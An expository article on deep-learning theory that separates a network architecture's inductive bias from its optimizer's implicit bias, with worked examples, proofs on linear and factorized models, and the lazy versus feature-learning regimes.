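# Separating the inductive bias of a neural network's architecture from the implicit bias of its optimizer

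## What the two biases are and how they can be told apart

The inductive bias of a learning system is whatever leads it to learn one function rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. In a neural network, this bias can come from the architecture or the optimizer. The architecture is the network's layers, connections and activation functions, but not the values of its weights. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts those weights until the network's outputs match the training labels. The usual choice is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the training error, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does the same using a few examples at a time. The optimizer's part of the inductive bias is called implicit bias because it isn't written into the training objective as a penalty.

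Researchers disagree about whether the architecture or the optimizer matters more. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that SGD is not the primary source of the bias. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave the optimizer more weight in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argued that the choice of optimizer changes what kind of solution training produces, and that engineers could use it to introduce inductive biases much as they now use architecture design.

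### The memorization puzzle

The dispute goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network, a version of Inception with about 1.65 million weights, fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of unseen test images correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives.

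A network that can memorize arbitrary labels can also fit the true training labels in ways that are useless on new images. Such solutions are easy to produce on purpose. Slides for the conference talk *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) show small networks that fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples, because the researchers trained them with SGD on a "poisoned" objective that rewarded the failure. Ordinary training rarely produces such solutions, so something selects among the interpolating solutions, the weight settings that fit every training example.

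Explicit penalties and similar aids explain little of Inception's test accuracy. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised it from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small part of the improvement over the 10% expected by chance. The same experiments suggest that architecture matters too. A plain fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained with the same family of optimizer, also fitted all the training images but reached only 52.39% on the test images, 33 points below Inception without those aids. That gap is hard to attribute to the optimizer alone, though it doesn't explain why either network beats chance.

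Even a complete account of where the preference comes from would not explain why it should be a good one. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that many accounts call the preference "simplicity" and explain no further, although they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to its performance on new data.

### Prior, posterior and optimizer distribution

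Mingard and colleagues gave definitions that make the comparison exact. The parameter-function map M takes each complete setting of the weights, θ, to the function f that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Now draw the weights at random from some distribution p(θ). The prior over functions is the probability that the untrained network computes f:

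P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the weight settings that give f.

Given a training set S, keep only the functions that fit all of it and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. This is the posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. Conditioning on S rules out the functions that do not fit it, and for any two that do, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors.

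Training works differently. It starts at some θ₀ drawn from a starting distribution q, and the optimizer carries the weights to an end point θ₁. The optimizer distribution is the probability that this process ends at f:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ₁) = f] P_OPT(θ₁|θ₀, S) q(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁

It measures the size of the set of starting points that lead to f. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to a fixed set of test images, since nobody can compare the networks on every possible input.

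Guess and check is a crude learning procedure that samples from the posterior without using gradients. It draws random weights, tests them on the training data, and redraws until they fit. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute a particular fitting function f, and P(S) the probability that they fit the training data. The chance that the first success computes f is then P(f) + (1 − P(S))P(f) + (1 − P(S))²P(f) + …, which sums to P(f)/P(S), the posterior probability of f. The procedure is slow, taking 1/P(S) draws on average. If random networks matched yes-or-no labels no more often than coin flips do, 32 training examples would take about four billion draws.

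Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* to explain why several gradient-free methods seemed to generalize about as well as SGD. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, quote them as saying that "the implicit bias of neural networks may arise from the volume disparity" between regions of weight space. Here "implicit bias" means the whole preference, not just the optimizer's part. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, state the hypothesis more precisely. They define the volume of a set of weight settings as its posterior probability, and the hypothesis is that settings that generalize well have much more volume than settings that don't, so guess and check would be much more likely to find them.

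The volume hypothesis is an incomplete explanation. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that a large "good" volume cannot be a basic property of the architecture, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as on the network. They treat it as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce functions of low complexity. The hypothesis would then hold where the true function is simple.

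### A network small enough to count

Suppose a model turns an input x into wx, where its one effective weight w is the product of two factors, w = ab, and a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine possible settings of a and b, five give w = 0, because a single zero factor is enough, and two each give w = 1 and w = −1. With three factors, 19 of the 27 settings give w = 0. Adding the third factor changes how often each value of w occurs, but not which values are possible.

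Suppose the training data rule out only w = −1. A single example requiring a non-negative output at x = 1 would do this. Guess and check with two factors then returns zero in 5 of the 7 remaining settings. Its preference for zero comes from the way the model builds w.

By comparison, a stepwise search, which is a rough stand-in for an optimizer, starts at a random setting. It stops if the setting fits the data, and otherwise moves one factor by one unit and checks again. Every start with w = −1 leads to zero, because the only available move changes a factor from 1 or −1 to 0. From any other start, the search stays where it is.

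| Number of factors | Prior probability of w = 0 | Guess and check returns 0 | Stepwise search returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/7 (71%) | 7/9 (78%) |
| 3 | 19/27 (70%) | 19/23 (83%) | 23/27 (85%) |

Both biases are visible here. In the guess-and-check column, the preference for zero grows with the number of factors and does not come from any search. With a single factor, the model has no preference between 0 and 1, but the stepwise search still returns 0 twice as often as 1 because 0 lies next to the excluded value. Neither preference is inherently good, since both favor the wrong value if the true w is 1.

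True gradient descent, with a and b as real numbers, depends even more sharply on its starting point. For a squared error ½(ab − y)², the slope is b(ab − y) with respect to a and a(ab − y) with respect to b. At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, so the weights never move, even when y = 1 and the fit is bad. With the same y, weights that start at a = b = 0.1 increase until they reach a solution.

### The basic test and its mirror image

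One way to tell the two biases apart is to hold the architecture fixed and change the search method. If SGD and guess and check return the same functions with the same probabilities, the posterior accounts for the outcome and SGD has added nothing. If SGD's solutions do better on new data, the improvement comes from SGD. In an early version of this experiment, Huang and colleagues trained one image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods (*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, 2019). All the trained networks generalized far better than a linear model, and the team concluded that the choice of optimizer could not be the main cause of the good generalization.

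That inference could fail because the thirteen optimizers could share a bias, for instance if they all start from small random weights and improve step by step. Guess and check is a better control because it doesn't follow a path through weight space. Two methods can also have equal average test accuracy and still make different mistakes, so comparing them function by function is a better test of whether they match than comparing their average accuracy.

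The reverse test keeps the training rule fixed and changes the network. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, surveys proofs that do this for networks without nonlinear activations, which can compute only linear functions at any depth. Under the same training rule, a fully connected network and one with diagonal weight matrices settle on different linear functions. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, combined the two tests. They widened or deepened a network and compared how the results of SGD and of guess and check changed. They attributed a change to the architecture if it appeared under both methods and to SGD if it appeared only under SGD.

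### Where the line blurs

An architecture's bias is defined only once someone chooses a distribution over weights. The architecture determines which functions are possible, but how common each one is depends on that distribution. In the two-factor model, if each factor is zero with probability 1/10 instead of 1/3, then w = 0 has prior probability 0.19, while 1 and −1 have 0.405 each, so zero goes from the most likely value to the least likely. Volume also depends on the choice of coordinates, because weights spread evenly in one set of coordinates can be bunched up in another. This applies to guess and check from a uniform distribution on [−1, 1], which the slides for the 2023 talk describe as a method whose only bias is volume.

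According to Mingard and colleagues, earlier measurements on networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) found that reasonable choices of weight distribution barely changed P(f). In a ReLU network without bias terms, the scale of the weights does not affect the result of guess and check, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant rescales the outputs without changing which class has the highest output. This argument does not cover changes in the shape of the distribution or in the correlations between weights, which need to be checked separately.

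SGD does depend on the scale. When Peleg and Hein replaced a wide starting distribution with a standard narrower one, SGD's average test accuracy on a small digit task rose from 83.6% to 96.3%, while guess and check was unaffected. That gain is due to the optimizer if the starting point counts as part of the training procedure. But the starting distribution is also what most people mean by a "random network", and in the formulas above it can be the same distribution that defines the prior.

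Parameterization, the way weights are turned into a function, is just as hard to assign to either the network or the optimizer. Suppose a model stores a positive weight w as u² and runs gradient descent on u with infinitely small steps. Then u changes at the rate −2u·L′(w), where L′ is the slope of the error with respect to w, and so w changes at the rate −4w·L′(w). To someone who looked only at w, this would be an unusual optimizer that moves large weights quickly and small ones slowly. Li and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*. For a class of parameterizations that they call commuting, gradient descent in the new weights is equivalent, in the limit of infinitely small steps, to mirror descent in the old ones. Mirror descent is a variant of gradient descent with a different measure of distance, which here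 depends only on the parameterization and the starting point. They also proved the converse, that a suitable parameterization reproduces any such mirror descent. The same change can therefore be described as a change of network or a change of optimizer, and no experiment on the resulting functions could decide between the two descriptions.

Even with clear definitions, the separate effects of architecture and optimizer need not add up to their combined effect. In the small model, switching from guess and check to the stepwise search raises the frequency of zero by 17 percentage points when there is one factor and by less than 3 when there are three. Going from one factor to three adds 33 points under guess and check and 19 under the stepwise search. No figure in the table is "the architecture's share", because the effect of the architecture depends on the optimizer, and vice versa. Real networks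 behave similarly. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as they enlarged the training set from 30 to 600 examples. A claim that the architecture explains some fixed percentage of generalization therefore applies only to one network, one amount of data and one starting distribution.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have come at the question from several directions, and the results do not all bear on the same part of it.

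- Proofs about gradient descent can show exactly which solution a given training rule reaches. They mostly cover simplified networks or unlimited training time, and Vardi notes that the bias of common designs with skip connections, such as ResNets, is still poorly understood.
- Samples of untrained networks measure the prior P(f) directly. They cannot show whether training preserves it.
- Comparisons of trained networks with the posterior test whether P_OPT and P_B agree function by function, but for networks of realistic size the posterior has to come from an approximation.
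- Guess and check needs no such approximation. Its cost has kept it to training sets of a few dozen examples.
- Volume measurements estimate how much of weight space holds good and bad solutions without waiting for a lucky draw, so they reach larger training sets. They rely on specialised sampling methods and, in Pakman and colleagues' case, on networks whose weights take only two values.
- Proofs about random fitting weights study what Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call the "dumbest possible" learner. Nobody could run it on a large network. The proofs can establish that good generalization is possible with no help from the optimizer, though not that SGD generalizes for the same reason.
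- Optimizer swaps work at full scale and show whether the choice of optimizer changes the solution. Since nearly all practical optimizers use gradients, a null result says little about the bias they have in common.
- Large language models are the systems to which many people want to apply the answer. Random sampling of weights that fit their training data is out of reach, so the evidence there has to be indirect.

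## Proofs that parameterization changes what gradient descent learns

Networks that can compute the same set of functions can learn different ones under the same training rule, because their outputs depend on their weights in different ways. For models that compute only linear functions, researchers can calculate by hand which function training produces.

### One data point, two answers

A linear model with two inputs predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, or w·x for short. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with label y = 2. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fits it, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8).

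In the first case, gradient descent updates w₁ and w₂ directly, starting from zero. For the squared error ½(w·x − y)², the gradient is (w·x − y)x, which is a multiple of x. The weights therefore stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2), and the only point on that line that fits the example is (0.4, 0.8).

With more examples, the gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of those inputs. Let w be the fitting solution that training reaches and w′ any other fitting solution. Their difference d = w′ − w gives an output of zero on every training input, so it is perpendicular to all of them and hence to w. By Pythagoras, |w′|² = |w|² + |d|². Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the fitting solution with the smallest L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. Vardi notes that from any other start, it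 converges to the fitting solution nearest to that start.

Now write each weight as a difference of two squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and run gradient descent on u and v. Every real number is a difference of two squares, so the model can still compute all linear functions and no others. Let gⱼ be the slope of the error with respect to wⱼ. With infinitely small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, the chain rule gives

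duⱼ/dt = −2gⱼuⱼ and dvⱼ/dt = 2gⱼvⱼ

Each factor grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so it changes exponentially. If every uⱼ and vⱼ starts at the same value α, then w starts at zero and afterwards

wⱼ = α²(exp(4sⱼ) − exp(−4sⱼ)), where sⱼ = −∫ gⱼ dt

sⱼ is the running sum of the pushes on coordinate j. In the example, the second coordinate always gets twice the push of the first, so s₂ = 2s₁. When w₂ is close to 1, exp(4s₂) is about 1/α². exp(4s₁) is the square root of that, about 1/α, so w₁ is about α² × 1/α = α. With α = 0.01 the weights finish near (0.01, 0.995), and as α shrinks to zero they approach (0, 1).

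This solution has the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights: 1 for (0, 1) against 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). The proof for any number of examples uses the same formula. Define qⱼ = 2sⱼ/log(1/α). As α goes to zero, qⱼ must tend to 1 for a weight that ends at a fixed positive value and to −1 for one that ends at a fixed negative value. For a weight that ends at zero, qⱼ must end up between −1 and 1. The vector q is a combination of the training inputs, so the sum Σqⱼw′ⱼ is the same for every fitting solution w′. This sum equals the L1 norm of the solution that training reaches. It is at most the L1 norm of any other fitting solution, because no qⱼ is larger than 1 in size, so no fitting solution has a smaller L1 norm. In the example, q = (½, 1), and the first weight goes to zero because its q is below 1.

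*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proved the result for w = u², which allows only non-negative weights, assuming the limit exists and fits the data. Vardi's survey gives the version with u² − v² and also covers the opposite limit, where α is very large and the solution again has the smallest L2 norm. A small L1 norm favors sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. This helps if only a few inputs matter, but it can hurt if many matter a little.

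### Fully connected and convolutional networks

In classification with labels of 1 and −1, the usual losses never reach zero, so once the network has separated the two classes, its weights keep growing and only their direction converges. For a plain linear model, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest L2 margin, which is the direction of the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

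In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when the same linear function comes from a network of L layers without activation functions. Training moves the network's weights, taken together, toward the smallest sum of squares that keeps every example at a margin of at least 1. The function the network learns therefore depends on the smallest sum of squared weights needed to produce each overall weight vector β.

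In a diagonal network, each βⱼ is a product of L separate weights. The sum of their squares is smallest when all L weights have the same size, |βⱼ|^(1/L), which gives a sum of L|βⱼ|^(2/L). In a fully connected network, the smallest sum of squared weights depends only on the overall length of β, so depth does not change which β minimizes it. A convolutional layer slides one filter along the input. In the Fourier domain, where β becomes a set of frequency coefficients β̂ⱼ, this multiplies each frequency by its own number, so a convolutional network is a diagonal network acting on frequencies.

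| Linear network of depth L | Smallest total of squared weights that gives β | What gradient descent favors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | L‖β‖₂^(2/L) | Largest L2 margin, at any depth |
| Diagonal | L Σ\|βⱼ\|^(2/L) | Few nonzero weights |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | L Σ\|β̂ⱼ\|^(2/L) | Few frequencies |

The last two rows are L(2/L) penalties, which become more severe with depth. At depth 2, two coefficients of size ½ have the same total penalty as one of size 1. At depth 4, their total penalty is 41% larger than that of one coefficient of size 1.

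These theorems assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. For convolutional networks deeper than two layers, the penalty is no longer convex, and the proof guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. The convolutional results also assume filters as wide as the whole input, while practical filters are much narrower. Convergence can also be very slow. Vardi notes that for a plain linear model, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks like 1/log T after T steps.

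### Matrix factorization

When a linear model has several outputs, its weights form a matrix, and depth then matters for fully connected networks too. The relevant kind of simplicity is low rank. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, which plays the role that the L1 norm plays for vectors.

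A standard test is matrix completion, in which the learner is given some entries of a low-rank matrix and must fill in the rest. Gradient descent on the entries themselves cannot do this, because the error does not depend on the unseen entries, so they keep their initial values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues studied a related problem in which each measurement is a weighted sum of entries. They wrote the unknown matrix as UUᵀ and trained U. For a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 and 300 measurements, gradient descent from near zero reconstructed the matrix well even when U had enough columns to impose no limit on rank.

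They conjectured that, as the step size and starting weights shrink to zero, this procedure always finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their order of multiplication doesn't matter. Such matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so the problem splits into separate coordinates that each behave like w = u² above.

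*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended that proof to products of any number of matrices. Its experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 contradicted the proof's apparent implication that depth makes no difference. With only a few entries revealed, products of three or four matrices gave more accurate reconstructions than products of two. Compared with the matrix of smallest nuclear norm, all of these products had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values are large enough to matter. With many entries revealed, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the lowest rank, so earlier evidence from such cases could not show whether gradient descent favors a small nuclear norm or a low rank.

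The same paper gives a mechanism. If consecutive factors start out balanced in size, each singular value σ of a product of N matrices changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times the slope of the loss in its direction. For a single matrix the exponent is 0, so the rate doesn't depend on the singular value's size. With equal slopes, a singular value of 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than one of 1 when there are two factors, and about 460 times more slowly when there are three. Large singular values can therefore fit the data before the small ones have grown.

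*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) describes the order in which gradient descent learns a matrix's eigenvalues. When the whole matrix is observed and every eigenvalue starts at α, an eigenvalue with target μ stays near zero until about time log(1/α)/(2μ) and then jumps to μ. An eigenvalue with target 2 therefore appears in half the time of one with target 1, and the rank rises one step at a time. For partial observations, Li, Luo and Lyu argued that two-factor gradient flow from a vanishingly small start matches an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm begins with rank one and trains until the error stops falling. If the error is not yet minimal, it adds one small new component in the steepest direction and trains again. The match requires assumptions, such as a unique steepest direction at each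 stage, but they were able to use it to construct a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. For three or more factors, they proved a match only for the early part of training. They also found that deeper products do not need such a small start.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used a 2 × 2 matrix to prove that no other norm can replace the nuclear norm as the explanation for what gradient descent learns. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry is unknown. Setting the unknown entry to zero gives the smallest nuclear norm. But every completion has determinant −1, and gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices never changes the sign of the determinant. If the product starts with a positive determinant, which happens half the time under common random starts, the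 flow can approach a fit but never reach one. As the bottom-right entry shrinks towards zero, the top-left entry grows at least as fast as its reciprocal, so every norm goes to infinity. Meanwhile, the two singular values move apart and the effective rank falls towards 1.

This result settles the question about norms. It gives weaker support to Razin and Cohen's suggestion that gradient descent minimizes rank, because the argument depends on the sign of a determinant and covers only half of the starting points. Gradient descent is better described, on the evidence, as greedy low-rank learning, which need not find the lowest possible rank.

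### When a parameterization amounts to mirror descent

The u² − v² parameterization amounts to training the original model with mirror descent. Solving the formula for sⱼ gives sⱼ = ¼ arcsinh(wⱼ/2α²), where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine. Since sⱼ changes at the rate −gⱼ, it follows ordinary gradient descent, except that the slopes are taken with respect to w. Mirror descent does this without u and v by applying each gradient step to s and then converting s back to w.

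Mirror descent has a potential, a function ψ(w) whose slopes are the transformed weights s. In linear regression, according to Vardi, mirror descent that starts where ψ is smallest ends at the fitting solution with the smallest ψ. Here ψ is the sum of the integrals of ¼ arcsinh(wⱼ/2α²) over all the weights. For tiny α, the arcsinh is nearly constant apart from its sign, so ψ is close to a multiple of the L1 norm. For large α, it is nearly a straight line, so ψ is close to a multiple of the squared L2 norm. The same formula for ψ therefore accounts for both solutions, (0, 1) when α is tiny and (0.4, 0.8) when it is large.

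The equivalence requires infinitely small steps, and it also requires that the total of the pushes determine the weights, regardless of their order. Measurement matrices that do not commute break this second condition, because a push along A₁ and then A₂ produces a different matrix from a push along A₂ and then A₁. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues showed that, with as few as two measurements, alternating small pushes can generally move the matrix in directions that neither measurement supplies by itself. The end point then depends on the path, and this derivation no longer yields a fixed potential.

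Even then, the factorization can look like an optimizer. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X = UUᵀ, then gradient flow on U moves X at the rate −(GX + XG), up to a constant factor. This rule depends on X but not on U, so one could apply it directly to X. Unlike mirror descent, the rule has no general formula for what it minimizes.

### Natural gradient as a control

Natural gradient descent can be used to test how much the parameterization contributes, because with infinitely small steps it follows the same path through the space of functions under every parameterization. It measures the size of a step by how much the model's predicted probabilities change, not by how far the weights move. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. The path is the same only if F and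 the matrix of derivatives that links the weights of one parameterization to those of another both keep full rank.

Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021), in *Depth Without the Magic*, compared natural gradient descent with ordinary gradient descent on problems where the bias of ordinary gradient descent is known to help. Matrix completion is the cleaner of their two tests, because F is then a multiple of the identity with respect to the matrix entries. Natural gradient flow on any factorization that meets the rank condition therefore acts like gradient descent on the entries, correcting the observed ones and leaving the others unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent on two factors responds to an error in one entry by changing a row of one factor and a column of the other, which also changes other entries of the product. In experiments with rank-5 matrices, ordinary gradient descent recovered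 low-rank solutions from few observations. Natural gradient descent failed at every depth, even after an extensive search over training settings.

Their other test was a classification task with 1,000 inputs, of which 20 mattered. With fewer than 1,000 examples, gradient descent on two- and three-layer diagonal networks reached up to 90% accuracy on new data, while natural gradient descent stayed at chance. A four-layer network did no better than a plain linear model after two million steps. They suspected that training had been too short for the four-layer network's stronger preference to show.

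The chance-level score is less decisive than it looks, because with fewer examples than inputs, a Fisher matrix F averaged over the training examples has no inverse, and the invariance holds only for the outputs on those examples. In the example with x = (1, 2), F has rank one, and the usual substitute for its inverse only rescales the gradient. Natural gradient then follows the same curves as gradient descent, to (0.4, 0.8) in one parameterization and towards (0, 1) in the other, so it does not remove the effect of parameterization. Averaging F over many inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance restores the invariance, and both parameterizations then lead to (0.4, 0.8). Kerekes and colleagues obtained a more convincing result with a second version that averaged F over a much larger sample. It did better than the first version but still fell short of gradient descent on diagonal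 networks.

Under natural gradient, parameterization still affects the starting point. A product of several random matrices tends to have low effective rank even before training, and more so with more factors. To measure this effect separately, the team trained two-factor models whose starting product had the distribution of a six-factor one. This change made a negligible difference under ordinary gradient descent. In these linear models, at least, the useful bias arises during training and not from the distribution of starting functions.

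### Nonlinear networks

With nonlinear activations, usually only the first half of the argument about linear networks still holds. Vardi describes a theorem for homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. ReLU networks without skip connections or bias terms are an example. Once the classification loss is low enough, the direction of the weights under gradient flow converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights at a given margin. Researchers know what this implies about the function the network computes only in special cases.

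With the squared error, even for a single ReLU neuron, no useful function of the weights exactly describes which solution gradient flow from zero reaches, because any function it always minimized would have to be constant over all nonzero weights. An approximate description is possible, since the L2 norm of the solution is at most twice the smallest possible. The evidence on rank is mixed. Razin and Cohen found in experiments that gradient descent favors low rank in tensor factorization, which corresponds to a nonlinear network that multiplies signals together. However, Vardi reports a proof that gradient flow with the squared error is not biased towards low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks on small datasets.

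### Where the credit belongs

The researchers who proved these results attribute the bias to different sources. In their 2018 paper, Gunasekar and colleagues attributed "much, if not most" of the inductive bias of overparameterized models to the optimization algorithm. Kerekes and colleagues wrote that the biases of gradient-based learning depend to a large extent on the parameterization. Their mathematics is compatible, since both describe the effect of a particular update rule combined with a particular parameterization. Changing either one can turn an L2 preference into an L1 preference. Splitting w into u² − v² does this, and in linear classification so does keeping w and replacing gradient descent with coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time.

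Applying guess and check to the two-weight example tests whether the architecture's prior could explain the same preference. If u and v come from a standard normal distribution, values of w₁ and w₂ near zero are especially common. Among draws that fit x = (1, 2) and y = 2, the density has peaks at both sparse solutions, (0, 1) and (2, 0), but the draws are spread along the whole line. Gradient descent from a tiny initialization always goes to (0, 1), the solution with the smallest L1 norm. The prior favors sparse weights but doesn't single out that solution.

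The bias therefore comes from the combination of gradient descent and parameterization, as Razin and Cohen also conclude. Yet replacing SGD with guess and check makes all of it look like the optimizer's bias. This happens, for example, in Alexander and colleagues' proof that guess and check on wide matrix factorizations does no better than chance. The same kind of bias looks like the architecture's when an experiment keeps SGD and replaces a fully connected network with a convolutional one.

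## Initialization scale and the lazy and feature-learning regimes

What a network learns depends on the size of its initial weights as well as on its architecture and update rule. In the two-weight model, training from large values of u and v ends near (0.4, 0.8), and training from tiny values ends near (0, 1). In bigger networks, large initial weights or a large multiplier on the output lead to the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Smaller scales lead to the feature-learning (or rich) regime, in which training changes the features substantially.

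### Linearization and the neural tangent kernel

Let f(θ, x) be a network's output on input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the initial weights. Close to θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side can be highly nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the weights, with the derivatives at θ₀ as its features. If the approximation stays accurate throughout training, the earlier result for linear models applies, so gradient descent on the squared error finds the solution that fits the training data with the smallest change in the weights.

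The chain rule shows how training on one input affects the output on another. Under gradient flow on the squared error ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the output at any x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. If K(x, xᵢ) is large, correcting an error on xᵢ also moves the output at x. The equation holds for any network, but K normally changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays constant during training in fully connected networks with infinitely wide hidden layers, if the connections are scaled by one over the square root of the width. As the width grows, K at initialization converges to a formula that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights.

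If the kernel stays constant, the network's inductive bias is fixed before training begins. With squared error, the network's errors decay exponentially along the kernel's principal components, fastest where the eigenvalue is largest. Functions that lie mostly in those leading components take less time and fewer examples to learn than others. Real networks meet the theory's assumptions only approximately. Besides infinite width, these include infinitely small steps and unlimited training time (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025).

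### Laziness without infinite width

Width is only one way to reach the lazy regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any model trained by gradient descent becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

Their argument compares two effects of a small gradient step. The step lowers the error by some fraction, and it changes the derivatives Df of the outputs by some fraction. Training is lazy if the error falls a long way before the derivatives change noticeably. For the squared error, this happens when

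κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² is much smaller than 1

where f₀ is the initial output, y the labels and D²f the second derivatives. Multiplying the output by c multiplies both Df and D²f by c, so the fraction shrinks by a factor of c. If f₀ is zero, the distance to the labels stays the same and κ falls in proportion to 1/c. Put simply, a large multiplier lets the network reach its labels with a small movement of the weights, and over a small movement the derivatives hardly change. Over a fixed training time, Chizat and colleagues proved that the distance the weights travel shrinks at least as fast as 1/c, and so does the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearization.

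In a homogeneous network of degree q, multiplying the initial weights by λ has the same effect as multiplying the output by λ^q. Dividing the labels by c is equivalent to multiplying the output by c, because (cf − y)² equals c²(f − y/c)². The condition on the initial output matters in all these cases. Researchers often meet it by subtracting the initial output from the network or by pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite sign, as the u² − v² model does.

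### A model solved at every scale

The u² − v² model makes it possible to follow the whole transition. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved that when every u and v starts at α and gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the fitting solution with the smallest value of

Q_α(w) = α² Σ q(wⱼ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

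This is four times the mirror-descent potential ψ described earlier, so it approaches a multiple of the squared L2 norm when α is large and a multiple of the L1 norm when α is tiny.

With x = (1, 2) and y = 2, the total push sⱼ on each weight is proportional to xⱼ, so the earlier formula for the weights becomes, for some number λ,

wⱼ = 2α² sinh(λxⱼ)

Fitting the label fixes λ through the equation α²(sinh λ + 2 sinh 2λ) = 1. Solving it numerically gives the following results.

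| Starting value α | Learned weights (w₁, w₂) | L1 norm | Growth of u₂ in training | Kernel weight on input 2 relative to input 1, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 1.200 | 1.002 times | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 1.197 | 1.22 times | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 1.048 | 9.8 times | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 1.005 | 100 times | 100 |

The last column shows a small example of feature learning. The kernel of this model is 4Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²)xⱼx′ⱼ, which starts as 8α² times the ordinary inner product and so weights both inputs equally. It stays that way when training starts from α = 10, but training from α = 0.01 makes the model about 100 times more sensitive to the second input than to the first, which is why nearly all of the fit ends up on w₂.

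The small-scale limit is harder to reach than the large-scale limit. A moderately large α gives almost exactly the L2 solution, but on some problems a close approximation to the smallest L1 norm needs an exponentially small α. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why the small-scale limit has been hard to show clearly in matrix factorization experiments. Training from a small initialization is also slow, because it starts near u = v = 0, a saddle point where the gradient vanishes.

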